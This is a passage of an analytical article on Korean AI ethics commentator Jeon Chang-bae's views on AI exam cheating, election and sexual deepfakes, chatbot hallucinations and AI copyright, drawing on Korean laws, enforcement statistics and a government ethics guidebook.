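# Jeon Chang-bae on Generative AI, Deepfakes and Misinformation

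## Who Jeon Chang-bae is and why Jeon puts prevention first

Jeon Chang-bae (전창배) is a South Korean commentator on AI ethics who chairs the board of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Ethics (IAAE, 국제인공지능윤리협회), a non-profit in Seoul. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Korean reporters have often asked Jeon about faked videos, election deception, copyright and false answers from chatbots. In the fullest of these interviews, Jeon's central argument is that society should act before AI causes harm.

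### The association and its partners

The IAAE promotes AI technology and AI ethics together, according to *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해…안전 고민하는 컨트롤타워 세워야* (박, 2026). Park Sang-hyuk (박상혁) interviewed Jeon for that article in the online newspaper Pressian on 1 December 2026. The group used to call itself 한국인공지능윤리협회, the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, and English-language press reports vary in how they give its present name. For example, Venture Square's *The International Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association Holds the '2025 ASC Conference'* (2025) uses one form in the headline and another, "International Association for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", in the first sentence.

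Titles also vary within Venture Square's article, which lists Kim Myung-joo as chairman and Jeon as director, then calls Jeon chairman a few paragraphs later. This is probably a result of translation, since Jeon's Korean title, 이사장, means head of the board, and Kim seems to have held the separate post of president. Kim is a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, and in November 2024 the Ministry of Science and ICT made Kim the first director of the state's AI Safety Research Institute. The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024) lists the presidency of the "International AI Ethics Association" among Kim's earlier roles. The association is therefore fairly close to the government that Jeon criticises.

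Much of the IAAE's work consists of agreements with public bodies and charities. In August 2022 it agreed with the Seoul Digital Foundation to do joint research and teach digital ethics to Seoul residents (Lim, *Seoul Digital Foundation, Joint Collaboration with the International Association for Artificial Intelligence*). It made an agreement with the city of Seoul in December 2025. In August 2026 the IAAE and the Jeonbuk provincial education office produced a guideline on AI literacy, and in October it drew up a charter on AI and children's rights with ChildFund Korea (초록우산), a children's charity. Its interest in prevention goes back at least to early 2023, when it signed an agreement with Genesis Lab, a maker of AI job-interview software, and the news outlet THE AI. The partners planned to study the ethical problems of conversational AI in advance and publish standards for it, according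 to *IAAE-Genesis Lab-The AI signed an MOU for business cooperation*.

Jeon does not oppose generative AI. In 2024 the IAAE co-hosted a conference on it that included lessons in writing prompts and a contest for AI-made art and music videos.

That conference also shows how thin the evidence for Jeon's views can be. The Asia Business Daily (2024) quotes Jeon as promising that visitors will "develop practical AI capabilities", which is publicity for an event and hardly a considered position. The newspaper adds that AI translation helped to produce the English text, so the exact wording is weak evidence. A long interview gives the reasoning behind an opinion, although the reporter picks the questions and edits the replies. A column under Jeon's own byline is better evidence, because Jeon chooses the subject and how to argue it. Guides and charters that the IAAE wrote with partners show what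 Jeon would endorse on the association's behalf, but they seldom show who wrote which sentence.

### Four terms

Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request. It learns patterns from very large collections of existing material and uses them to create something new. ChatGPT brought generative AI to the general public.

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video that passes for a real recording of a person. The US government's broader definition, which Matsuo quotes in *Deepfakes and Korean Society*, covers any media "synthetically created or manipulated using some form of machine or deep learning", so it would include an obvious cartoon as well as a forged speech.

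Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive. Misinformation is a broader term that also includes false content spread without that intent. The Korean government's AI ethics principles of August 2026 (관계부처 합동, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙*, 2026) list the spread of false and manipulated information among the threats to democratic decision-making.

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. It can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because the model generates text that is likely to follow from the request, and likely text can be wrong. A user who believes the answer and passes it on spreads misinformation in good faith.

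### The argument for prevention

Jeon spoke to 박 less than two weeks after a scandal over AI cheating had unsettled South Korea's university entrance exam. Jeon first argues that AI affects human beings far more than other technologies do, for good in solving hard mathematical problems and treating incurable diseases, and for ill in war and hacking. Jeon does not compare AI with technologies such as electricity or nuclear power, and the claim is hard to check. But the case for prevention requires only that some harms from AI are so large that preventing them is better than repairing them afterwards.

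Jeon says citizens, companies and the government are barely aware of AI ethics because the technology is still young (Jeon put ChatGPT's age at three years, but it had just turned four), advances very fast and is used far more by some people than others. This is overstated for the government, which by then had a safety institute, national ethics principles and a general AI law in force since January 2026. Jeon has a better case about the government's priorities. Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights*, which introduces an interview with a Korean digital-rights campaigner, likewise describes a government-led push "centered on speed and competitiveness".

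Jeon also says that the advance of AI cannot be reversed, but gives the size of the possible damage, rather than its permanence, as the reason for acting early. Size alone does not quite show that prevention is the core of AI ethics. A bank's error may cost its customers a fortune, but the bank can still refund them. Prevention should come first when no refund or apology can restore what people lost, so the argument also needs the premise that AI can cause such losses. Jeon's own example partly supports that premise.

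### Cheating in the entrance exam

The example is the College Scholastic Ability Test (수능, Suneung), the national university entrance exam, which students sat on 19 November 2026. Candidates in other exams had already cheated with smart glasses, which look like ordinary spectacles and can show the wearer an AI model's answers. The education authorities met in July, Jeon says, but produced nothing of substance, and measures appeared only a week before the test. By then the public had lost trust in the exam's fairness. Jeon compares the government to the farmer in the Korean proverb who mends the barn after losing the cow. Punishing cheats afterwards does not restore trust in the exam for honest candidates.

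There had been earlier warnings. 박 (2026), in *'스마트 안경' 착용시 수능 무효...다음해 응시자격도 정지*, reports that invigilators caught a candidate wearing smart glasses at a TOEIC English test in May, and two more at university essay exams on 3 and 10 October. The same report, from the news site inews24, suggests that "a week before" is too harsh. On 15 October, five weeks before the exam, the institute that runs it named smart glasses on its list of banned items. Anyone who wore them during the test would lose that year's result and the right to sit the next year's exam.

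Enforcement came even later than Jeon says. The government formed its emergency team only three days before the exam. *수능 스마트기기 전면 차단...정부 'AI 커닝' 종합대책 착수, '늑장조치' 비판* (서 and 정, 2026) describes the government's plan to collect every smart device and switch off public Wi-Fi at the exam sites, and the objection that phones could still connect to LTE and 5G networks. Stickers for the buttons on candidates' clothes, presumably to cover hidden lenses, came later still. So the government had a rule in time but no reliable way to enforce it, which is a narrower criticism than Jeon's but still a serious one.

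An earlier start could have removed some of the obstacles, since parliament can debate and amend a statute over a summer but not in three days. On 16 November, an education ministry official told a parliamentary committee that compulsory body checks need a basis in law, and that without one each candidate must consent. A lawmaker added that the Radio Waves Act allows signal jamming only in exceptional cases such as presidential security, the military and prisons. 박 (2026) reports both exchanges in *'수능 AI커닝' 우려에 교육부 장관 "매 교시 안경 점수점검…적발 시 엄하게 응징"*.

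Other gaps could have been closed without a new law. In the 2026 national exam for tax accountants, the agency in charge told exam sites to keep metal detectors ready, but its instructions to invigilators did not explain how to use them or how to recognise smart glasses, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *스마트안경·초소형카메라 'AI 커닝' 훨훨 나는데…감독 체계는 '걸음마'* (2026). A few pages of guidance, written months ahead, would have cost almost nothing, which makes this gap the best evidence for Jeon's view in the whole affair.

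Time would not have solved everything, however. A committee member asked the education minister, Choi Kyo-jin, whether he was confident of catching every candidate with a tiny camera on their clothes. He said he did not think he could, and later explained that he had been answering as if he were an invigilator. His deputy said that only cutting off communications would come close to catching everyone.

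### How much foresight prevention needs

The top scorer on the tax accountants' exam was suspected of using smart glasses, but confessed to investigators that the equipment was a smartphone, a miniature camera and a small monitor. 파이낸셜뉴스 calls AI cheating a foreseeable problem because current models can score highly on both the Suneung and professional exams. That seems right about the general danger, but the particular device was much harder to predict, and an invigilator trained to check glasses may miss a camera hidden in a button.

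Some preventive measures therefore need a more exact forecast than others. To collect all electronic devices at the door, the authorities need only expect that someone will try to bring AI into the room, whereas training staff to spot one product helps only if cheats use that product. Jeon does not draw this distinction, but it helps the case for prevention, because the authorities could have acted in July without knowing what cheats would use in November.

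Acting early also burdens people, even if the feared harm never happens. A preventive measure is worth having when the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than the harm it does. Jeon focuses on the size of the loss and says much less about how likely it is, how much of it a given measure would prevent, or how the measure affects people who would never have done anything wrong. Nearly all the exam candidates were such people. Searching each of them would be slow and intrusive, and the education ministry thought both searches and jamming were impractical, according to 용 (2026), in *수능 '전파차단' 고민 필요…시험장 신체수색, 입실시간 한계*. Even the modest October rule met opposition. On the day the institute published it, a union of secondary-school teachers launched a petition against a system that leaves so much of the exam's burden and risk to individual teachers.

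A weak forecast can justify a small measure that officials can easily drop, such as a page in the invigilators' manual, but searching every candidate needs stronger evidence. That evidence existed for exam cheating, which had already happened in other exam halls. In other areas, governments reason by analogy. *딥페이크서 아이들 지키자⋯유엔서 '아동용 AI 출시 전 점검' 논의* (정, 2026) describes a coalition of about twenty countries, including South Korea, that is considering official approval of certain AI services for children before release. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, urged its members not to repeat the experience of social media, whose harms governments recognised late. The analogy is reasonable, but if it proves wrong, the approval process will have kept useful services from children for no benefit. Jeon's wider worries about hacking, weapons and jobs include both things that have already happened,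 such as drones killing with the help of AI, and sweeping predictions, such as everyone eventually losing their job.

### Does ethics hold industry back?

Technology companies tend to describe the downside of caution as lost opportunity. Google's *AI와 우리의 미래*, a set of policy proposals for Korea, accepts that a safe future requires discussion of risks, but it calls for attention to AI's benefits and for innovation-friendly law. 박 put it to Jeon more bluntly that competition in AI is fierce and that stricter ethics and regulation might leave Korea behind.

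Jeon answers that critics mistake all of AI ethics and safety for red tape. Jeon proposes voluntary guidelines for most matters and laws for criminal conduct, such as secretly filming in a bathhouse with smart glasses, building killer robots or making sexual deepfakes. In Jeon's view, a company that says it cannot accept a ban on covert filming is a bad company.

Few in the industry would defend the conduct in these cases. The dispute is over duties on lawful products, and Jeon wants some of those too. Earlier in the same interview, Jeon suggests a legal rule that smart glasses must light up or make a sound when switched on, so that bystanders notice them. The rule may well be sensible, but it would bind every honest manufacturer and add to the cost of every pair. The reply that law is only for crimes therefore does not fit Jeon's own proposals.

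The comparison with other countries is stronger. Jeon points out that the United States and China lead the field and that both regulate more than Korea does. American states restrict what chatbots may tell children, New York keeps AI out of elementary and middle school lessons, and China requires a notice on deepfake content. Jeon adds that the leading AI companies themselves build in safeguards, for instance to stop their models from explaining how to make weapons. This is good evidence that a country can have both rules and a strong industry. It does not show that the rules impose no burden, since both countries have far more capital and computing power than Korea, and the same rules may weigh more on a smaller competitor.

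Jeon goes further and argues that developing ethics along with the technology could give Korea a strength of its own. Kim Myung-joo likewise told the IAAE's 2025 conference that AI safety could be the key to lasting national competitiveness. 정 (2026) reports in *한국, AI '모럴 리더십' 잡아야…안전·신뢰를 수출 경쟁력으로* that a panel convened by the technology newspaper 전자신문 in October 2026 made a similar case for safety and trust as selling points abroad. Whether they are right depends on what foreign customers will pay for.

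## Deepfakes in elections and in sexual abuse

The case for acting early against deepfakes is strongest where nobody can undo the harm, as in elections and sexual abuse. A forged video may make a candidate lose an election that the country will not hold again. A sexual image of a real person may circulate for years, no matter how many copies the platforms take down. These harms come about differently, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other, though politicians and reporters often treat them as one problem because the software is much the same.

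### One technique, two wrongs

An election deepfake harms a candidate mainly when voters believe it, but a sexual deepfake harms its victim even if nobody does. 김 and 안 (2026), in *어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다*, describe a victim who learned from a friend that someone had turned an ordinary social-media photo into a sexual image and was sharing it on the messaging app Telegram. The friend's message already called the picture a composite. In AP's *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*, a 30-year-old woman who received a barrage of fake nude images of herself is still in treatment for trauma three years later, even though she knew the images were fake.

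Consent decides whether a sexual image wrongs the person in it, but a candidate's consent to a deepfake does not protect voters from being misled. During the 2022 presidential campaign, both main candidates, Yoon Suk Yeol and Lee Jae-myung, used AI avatars of themselves to announce pledges. Both had agreed to the avatars, but a voter who mistook one for a recording would still have been wrong about what the candidate had said on camera.

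The lawyer 윤 (2026), in *AI를 둘러싼 규제를 생각해 본다*, asks whether the law should stop deepfakes or stop deception, and complains that deepfakes, which are not wrong in themselves, have sometimes been blamed. This is a good question for elections, since a forged photograph made by hand can mislead voters just as well. For sexual deepfakes, it leaves out the main harm, since a law against deception alone would not have helped the victim whose friend could already see that the picture was fake.

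The distinction between the two is not entirely clear. In *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea's presidential election* (Choi, 2025), Bae Sang-hoon, a professor of police administration, argues that sensational material can reinforce a bad opinion of a candidate whether or not it is accurate. If so, a clip that nobody believes may still lose the candidate votes. But a cruel cartoon can do the same, and few people would ban cartoons for that reason.

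### The night before the vote

Jeon described the electoral danger in February 2024, about two months before a parliamentary election. In The Korea Times' *April 10 elections under threat from AI deepfake manipulation*, Jeon's "most concerning scenario" is that someone uploads a deepfake defaming a candidate a day before the vote. The video gathers millions of views, and neither the press nor the government has time to verify it before the polls open. The danger comes mostly from the timing, because the candidate could answer the same video if it appeared a month earlier.

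For such a video to change a result, several things must hold together:

- It must reach people who can still vote in that contest. A count of views includes repeat viewings, children and residents of other constituencies, and South Korea's early voting means that many people have already voted by the eve of the election.
- Enough of those people must believe it.
- No effective correction must reach them in time. A candidate can deny a video within minutes, without waiting for a forensic test, although voters may not trust the denial.
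- It must change what they do. Kim Myung-joo, in the same article, expected AI-made misinformation to work mainly on swing voters.
- The votes lost must outweigh the lead. A candidate who is ahead by 1,000 votes loses if just over 500 supporters switch to the runner-up, or if just over 1,000 stay at home.

Small contests are therefore more vulnerable than Jeon's "millions of views" might suggest. A million views spread evenly over the 254 constituencies of a parliamentary election come to fewer than 4,000 in each, and only some of those viewers would meet the other conditions. In a county race, a few hundred views from the right voters could be enough, and fewer journalists are available to check the video.

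The closest precedent came before the June 2022 local elections, when a manipulated clip appeared to show Yoon, by then president, endorsing a conservative candidate for head of Namhae County. According to The Korea Times, viewers wrongly concluded that the president had abandoned political neutrality. Nobody has shown that the clip decided the race.

### A ban for ninety days

In December 2023, before Jeon spoke, parliament added Article 82-8 to the Public Official Election Act. The article, which took effect on 29 January 2024, prohibits making, editing, distributing, screening or posting AI-made sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality if they are for campaigning. The ban applies from 90 days before an election until election day. According to the newspaper 한국법률일보, the penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won (the maximum was about $37,000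 in early 2024). The National Election Commission identified 129 violations between 29 January and 16 February 2024. Jeon called the ban "a big step forward" but considered public awareness more important.

The requirement that a fake be hard to tell from reality fits an offence of deception, because it excludes crude images that fool nobody. But the article does not require the content to convey anything false about a candidate or to hurt anyone. In April 2025 the commission warned that a voter who posts an AI-made picture or voice of a favourite candidate, with words of support, may also break the law. The 2022 avatars would presumably be illegal today in the last 90 days of a campaign, if they were realistic enough.

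The commission has also read the test broadly. In April 2025, it and an industry body told web portals that a deepfake is unlawful if voters could possibly misunderstand it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. That test is much easier to meet than "hard to tell from reality", since somebody will misunderstand almost any joke. Open Net Korea, a digital-rights group, filed a constitutional complaint against the provision on 1 October 2025 (*Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions*, 2025). The objection that the rule is overbroad is strong, because mocking politicians during a campaign is a normal part of democracy, while sexual deepfakes raise no comparable difficulty.

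### The record of three elections

Officials have found far more deepfakes since Jeon's warning, and police have pursued few of the people behind them. The post counts below come from 경향신문, which cites the interior ministry, and from Digital Today. The suspect figures for 2025 and 2026 come from 최 (2026), *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*.

| Election | Deepfake posts | Suspects investigated | Suspects referred to prosecutors |
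|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, parliamentary | 388 found | No figure | No figure |
| June 2025, presidential | 10,510 found | 26 | 3 |
| June 2026, local | 10,319 deletion requests by 27 May | 87 | 26 |

The 2024 figures show no rush of fakes towards election day. The Asia Business Daily puts the commission's total at 387 for 29 January to 9 April, one fewer than the ministry's. Of those, 129 came in the first 19 days, and the daily average fell from nearly seven in that period to about five afterwards. These averages don't rule out a spike on the last evening, but none is on record.

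The jump to 10,510 a year later is harder to interpret because deepfake tools had improved and the authorities were also searching harder. In February 2024 Kim Myung-joo said that a convincing image took about ten minutes to make on a phone, and by April 2025 Choi said that a realistic campaign-style deepfake took less than two minutes. The commission set up a special team on 9 April 2025 and had new detection software from the National Forensic Service. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (2025) reports that the commission used the software when human monitors could not decide. According to Financial News (2025), the software helped detect and delete more than 10,000 items. Better searching therefore explains an unknown part of the increase, and the commission's broad reading of the law may explain some of it too.

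Many of the popular clips ridiculed politicians. One showed Yoon pulling a wig off the head of Han Dong-hoon, a fellow conservative, and had nearly 1.4 million views by mid-April 2025. Another put Lee in a detention cell. The wig clip shows that Jeon was right about reach, because a fake can come close to "millions of views" without a newspaper's help. It is weaker evidence that viewers believe fakes, since they can enjoy the joke while knowing that the scene never happened.

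As of April 2025, more than a year after the ban took effect, police had yet to indict anyone under it. OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025) lists the commission's first criminal complaint over deepfakes, against a YouTuber over false videos of Lee and the conservative candidate Kim Moon-soo. Yonhap reported the complaint on 29 May 2025, five days before the presidential election. In December 2025, MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) reported that a local election commission had fined two people 5 million won each. These were presumably administrative penalties for a lesser breach, since a commission imposed them and each was half the minimum criminal fine.

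In 2026 the commission still preferred deleting posts to seeking prosecution. Two weeks before the June local elections, it had asked platforms to remove 8,832 posts but had issued only 32 warnings and filed two criminal complaints and one request for investigation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). Police went further, referring 26 of their 87 deepfake suspects to prosecutors, about the same proportion as for election suspects in general. Deepfake suspects made up only about 1% of the 8,192 people police investigated over the elections. Police investigated far more people, 2,546, for false statements and other smears.

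None of this would have helped the candidate in Jeon's scenario much. Police announced their final figures on 4 December 2026, six months after the vote. The threat of prison may deter a campaign worker who expects the police to trace the video, but it means little to an anonymous poster abroad. Deletion is quicker, but the commission has to ask the platform to do it. The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong* reports that 11,105 illegal posts of all kinds from elections between 2022 and 2025 were still online despite such requests, and that overseas platforms were the slowest to act. That is only about 4 per cent of the 251,379 posts detected, so most requests do work eventually, though that may be too late when a post appears on the eve of an election.

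These records count posts and suspects, and contain no evidence that a deepfake changed the result of any of the three elections. The scenario remains possible, because a successful fake might go undetected and three elections are a short record. But Jeon offered it as the worst case, so it should not be read as a description of what usually happens. It is a better reason for modest preparation, such as a candidate's plan for issuing a fast denial, than for a broad ban on political images.

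### The Telegram cases of 2024

In *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a study for a provincial women's foundation, 백 and 박 (2025) trace the public alarm over sexual deepfakes to a case at Seoul National University in the first half of 2024. Cases at Inha University and among groups of schoolchildren followed in August. The Inha case involved a Telegram chat room that had reportedly been running since 2020 and had about 1,200 participants. Most of the victims were students or graduates of the university. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Another Deepfake Sex Crime Emerges on Campus, AI Threats Accelerate*, members shared the women's contact details and student numbers along with the images, and posted imitations of their voices.

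Other rooms came to light within days. The Korea Times' *More Koreans fall victim to deepfake sex crimes* (2024) describes one with more than 900 participants that targeted female soldiers, and another where an automated service turned photographs into fake nudes and made the first two for free. Nearly 227,000 users had joined the second. That figure is a count of accounts, and nobody had established where their owners lived or what each had done, but some commentators compared it with the number of taxis in Korea, as if each user were a Korean offender. An unconfirmed list of hundreds of schools with alleged victims also spread on X. Student councils told classmates to take down photographs of themselves, which put part of the burden of prevention on the likely victims.

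Telegram apologised in early September and removed 25 videos at the request of the Korean content regulator, as DW's *South Korea: Telegram apologizes for deepfake porn* (2024) reports. In October a court sentenced the main offender in the Seoul National University case to ten years in prison, according to OECD's *South Korean Court Sentences Men for Deepfake Pornography Targeting University Women* (2024). The maximum sentence for making or distributing a sexual deepfake was five years at the time of the offences, so other crimes presumably added to the term.

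### From distributing to possessing

That five-year maximum dated from 2020, when parliament first added sexual deepfakes to the law on sexual violence. The Asia Business Daily's *Side Effects of Generative AI like 'Deepfake' Crimes* explained in 2024 that prosecutors had to prove the maker intended to distribute the material, so a suspect who claimed to have kept it for private use was hard to punish in practice. BizHanKook's *‘Flash in the pan when incidents hit, copy-paste content’* adds that sentences were lighter than those for secretly filmed material.

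Courts were lenient even when prosecutors could prove the offence. Of 71 first- and second-instance rulings on deepfake crimes between 2020 and 2023, The Korea Times counted 35 suspended sentences. The other 36 were prison sentences, 31 for deepfakes together with other sexual crimes and five for deepfakes alone. Many cases never reached court. NPR (2024) cited police statistics showing an arrest rate of 48 per cent for fake sexual material in 2023, far below the rate for other digital sexual offences.

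*South Korea will increase criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes* (Lim, 2024) reported that officials were promising heavier penalties by 29 August, after that month's scandal. *Build an international body to stop deepfakes* records a decision on 30 August to punish people who possess, buy or view the material. In September, the National Assembly amended the law to remove the need to prove intent to distribute, raise the maximum sentence for making or distributing sexual deepfakes to seven years, and set a maximum of three years for possessing, buying, storing or viewing them.

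The amendment also settled, for legal purposes, a disagreement about whether making a sexual deepfake is wrong even if the maker never shares it. The stronger view seems to be that it is, because the maker has used a real person's body without consent, and that person cannot make sure the file stays private. A private file can become public in seconds, and under the old rule the police could often do little until it had. The opposing view is that an image kept on its maker's phone has not yet hurt anybody, and that the state should be slow to police what people keep in private. Viewing is a harder case, because somebody may open an image in a chat room without knowing what it is, so proof of knowledge matters a good deal.

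The Korea Times (2026) reports that an August 2026 bill by Representative Huh Young and nine other lawmakers would make it a crime to create, distribute or possess sexually explicit AI material even when it shows no real person. Such material is not a sexual deepfake, since it depicts no real person who could refuse consent. The bill's supporters therefore need a justification other than lack of consent, such as the difficulty of proving whose face an image shows.

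### Suspects and victims

The most recent police figures are easy to misread because a total for deepfakes often appears beside a total for all online sexual crime. Police told a forum covered in The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* that a 2025 crackdown had detected 1,553 deepfake offences, or 35.2 per cent of all the cybersex crimes it found. Police caught 3,557 suspects in the crackdown, but that total covers cybersex crimes of every kind. Of these suspects, 1,761 (49.5 per cent) were teenagers, though the newspaper incorrectly gave the share as 47.6 per cent. The larger figure of 15,612 for 2024 covers all reported digital sex crimes.

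Earlier police figures for deepfake crimes alone were 156 in 2021, 160 in 2022 and 180 in 2023. The 2025 number is more than eight times the 2023 figure, but the behaviour itself may not have grown as fast. By 2025 the police were running a special crackdown under a wider law, and more victims probably came forward after the scandal.

Young people make up most of the suspects. Teenagers accounted for 75.8 per cent of deepfake suspects in 2023, and AP reported in October 2024 that they were more than 80 per cent of the 387 people detained so far that year. The headline of 송 (2026), *딥페이크 가해자 10명 중 6명이 '10대'…정부, AI윤리교육 만든다*, puts the share at six in ten. The periods and counting methods may differ, so the lower figure is weak evidence of a fall. According to figures given at the forum, more than 90 per cent of deepfake suspects were in their teens or twenties.

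South Korea's privacy regulator said in September 2025 that children and teenagers were 46 per cent of deepfake sex-crime victims, according to *Children nearly half of deepfake sex-crime victims, South Korean regulator warns* (Lee, 2025). In most school cases, boys target girls, though teachers have also been victims. Among adults, entertainers are especially at risk. Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* cites an analysis by the security firm Security Hero in which South Korean women, including pop stars, appear in more than half of all deepfake pornographic videos online.

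### What punishment can do

In the Pressian interview of December 2026, Jeon says it would make no sense to leave deepfake sex crimes unpunished, and hardly anyone disagrees. The remark does not address the open questions of how severe the penalties should be, how far they should reach beyond the maker, and what to do with a fifteen-year-old offender. Kim Myung-joo was more specific in August 2024. He wanted the government to teach the public that deepfakes are serious and unethical, and he called for harsher penalties because leniency towards first-time offenders was not deterring anyone.

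Harsher penalties deter people who know that they are committing a crime and expect the police to find them. But Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told the forum that young suspects often treated the images as entertainment to share with friends and said they had not realised the offence was serious. This is a reason to teach ethics in schools, and the government began designing such lessons in July 2026. Whether offenders expect to be found depends partly on companies abroad. Police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms, and received answers to about 58 per cent.

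The case for punishment is still stronger for sexual deepfakes than for election deepfakes. Jeon's preferred defence against a forged campaign video is a public that does not take images at face value, which can work before any official has examined the video. The same scepticism does little to protect a student whose classmates are sharing a picture they know is fake. Jeon does not draw this distinction, but it fits Jeon's recommendations in each case.

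## False answers, copyright and what users need to know

Jeon helped to write *생성형 AI윤리 가이드북* ("Generative AI Ethics Guidebook"), a practical guide for ordinary users that the Korea Communications Commission and the National Information Society Agency published in December 2023. Jeon's co-authors were two lawyers, Kim Jin-wook (김진욱) and Baek Kyung-tae (백경태); Jung Pil-woon (정필운), a professor at Korea National University of Education; and Joo Yoon-kyung (주윤경), an official of the agency. A freelance writer adapted the text. None of the answers is credited to an individual, so the advice does not show what Jeon alone thinks on any point.

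Most of the book is answers to 24 questions from imaginary users. Each question has a short answer in plain language and a longer explanation, and the short answer is sometimes stronger than the explanation justifies.

### Checking an AI answer

The five authors trace hallucination to limits in a model's data and algorithms, and they did not expect a quick solution. They tell readers to confirm anything doubtful with a search and to use several AI models side by side. Anyone who uses AI to prepare a work report should check its facts, including statistics, before handing it in.

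Readers who check an answer only when they doubt it can miss errors, though, because a false answer usually reads as well as a true one. The authors cite a University of Toronto study from May 2023, in which researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 150 questions from Canadian and American radiology exams. The models did well enough overall to pass, but they used confident language even when they were wrong. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but readers who see fewer mistakes may also be less alert to them. It seems safer to decide what to check by how much harm a wrong answer could do, and to check a drug dose or a legal deadline however convincing the answer sounds.

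Comparing several models' answers also protects users less than it appears to. Models learn from much of the same material, so two of them may give the same wrong answer. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, gives an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's joke about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact. A second model could easily have repeated the joke, but a reader who opened the original page had a good chance of recognising it.

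The guidebook contains a few mistakes of its own. It says that a judge who used ChatGPT to draft a ruling was in the United States, but the judge was in Colombia. One chapter correctly names Stability AI as the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but another swaps the two names.

### Who answers for a false statement

According to the guidebook, the person who writes a document is responsible for it, so an employee who puts a hallucination into a business plan cannot blame the model. The guidebook describes a 2023 New York case in which two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge Kevin Castel fined them $5,000. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but held that they must make sure whatever they file is accurate.

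The authors explain that inventing and distributing fake news is not illegal in itself. It can become a crime if the story damages the reputation of a real person or company and the poster realises this, even if the poster meant it as a joke. The victim can also sue for damages. The short answer omits the condition about reputation and includes a warning that anyone who knew the information was fake may face punishment, so a satirist who read only that version might give up a lawful joke.

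Neither version discusses someone who passes on a hallucination in good faith. A criminal conviction seems unlikely because the offence, as the authors describe it, depends on what the poster knew. A civil claim is more plausible. Article 750 of the Civil Act, which the authors quote in an answer about leaked company secrets, covers unlawful harm caused intentionally or through negligence. Someone who repeated a damaging claim without checking it might therefore have to pay compensation, and a court would presumably expect more checking from a journalist than from a teenager.

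The advice is least convincing when the model itself produces a defamatory answer. The authors say that the law cannot punish an AI model, because it is not human, and that users should correct the prompt or supply better information so that the model does not repeat the statement. But a correction in one conversation may never affect anyone else's. The company that runs the model is far better placed to fix the problem, so a user would do better to report the statement to the company. The authors do not mention the company in this answer, although in the introduction they ask companies to design their services responsibly.

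### Who owns AI output

The first copyright question is whether someone who has made new content with generative AI can own the copyright. The authors answer that the person cannot own what the model produced automatically but can own any creative expression they added to it.

The reason is that Article 2 of the Copyright Act defines a work as a creation that expresses human thoughts or feelings. The Supreme Court has also tied creativity to the author's mental effort. The guidebook supports this with a patent ruling from June 2023, in which the Seoul Administrative Court held that an AI system cannot be an inventor. The question is harder when a user writes a long and detailed prompt. Some lawyers would treat that user as the author of the result, but the guidebook does not specify how much detail would be enough.

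A person who posts an unedited AI picture cannot stop others from copying it, because the picture itself has no copyright. This is true even if the AI company's terms of use give the user all the company's rights in the output. Copying the picture is still risky, because it may closely resemble an older work whose owner does have rights.

A later chapter gives a less clear answer about a company logo made with AI. It says that the law leaves ownership unclear, and it mentions a view that the AI provider holds the rights. The two chapters may have had different drafters. The earlier answer is better supported, since it rests on the statute and court rulings. The later chapter also suggests that a note explaining what the AI and the human each did could practically remove the risk of infringement, or at least reduce liability. That is doubtful, because a logo that copies someone else's trademark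 can confuse customers even with an honest note.

The culture ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission wrote their own guide, *생성형 AI 저작권 안내서* (2023), for AI companies, rights holders and users after consulting a working group of academics, lawyers and industry representatives. It too explains the Copyright Act as it stood and does not propose a new kind of ownership for AI output.

### A cover song in a famous voice

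Another user has made a cover song with AI in a popular singer's voice and asks whether sharing it online would cause trouble. The answer given is that it certainly would, unless everyone with rights in the song and the voice has agreed.

The song and the voice raise separate problems. Lyricists and composers keep their rights no matter who sings. A cover that changes only the voice may therefore infringe their right of reproduction, and a new arrangement may infringe their right to make derivative works. Posting either version may also infringe their right of transmission. The performers and the producer of the original record have related rights.

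Article 10 of the Constitution protects a person's voice. In 2019 the Seoul Central District Court recognised a right not to have one's voice recorded, played, broadcast, copied or distributed without good reason. An AI cover contains no actual recording of the singer, but the authors argue that a model can reproduce a voice only after learning from samples of it, and that this process copies the voice. The argument is reasonable but might not persuade a court, especially if the copying happened abroad or a human impersonator supplied the samples.

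A harder case is one of the guidebook's own examples, in which fans made Michael Jackson, who died in 2009, "sing" a song by the Korean group Fifty Fifty. The authors do not explain who could consent on his behalf, but they mention elsewhere that in December 2022 the government proposed a Civil Act amendment that would let people control the commercial use of their identity and pass that right to their heirs. They also describe a rule against unfair competition, in force since June 2022, that prohibits the unauthorised business use of a well-known person's identifying features. That rule seems relevant to anyone who earns money from such covers, although the answer about cover songs does not mention it.

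Listeners usually know that these songs are AI-made, but being open about the use of AI does not make up for the lack of consent. The same is true of sexual deepfakes, where the stakes are much higher.

### Work used for training

The third user discovers that an AI model has learned from their writing, pictures or music without permission. According to the short answer, the user can ask the company to remove the work from its training data at once and to stop the infringement.

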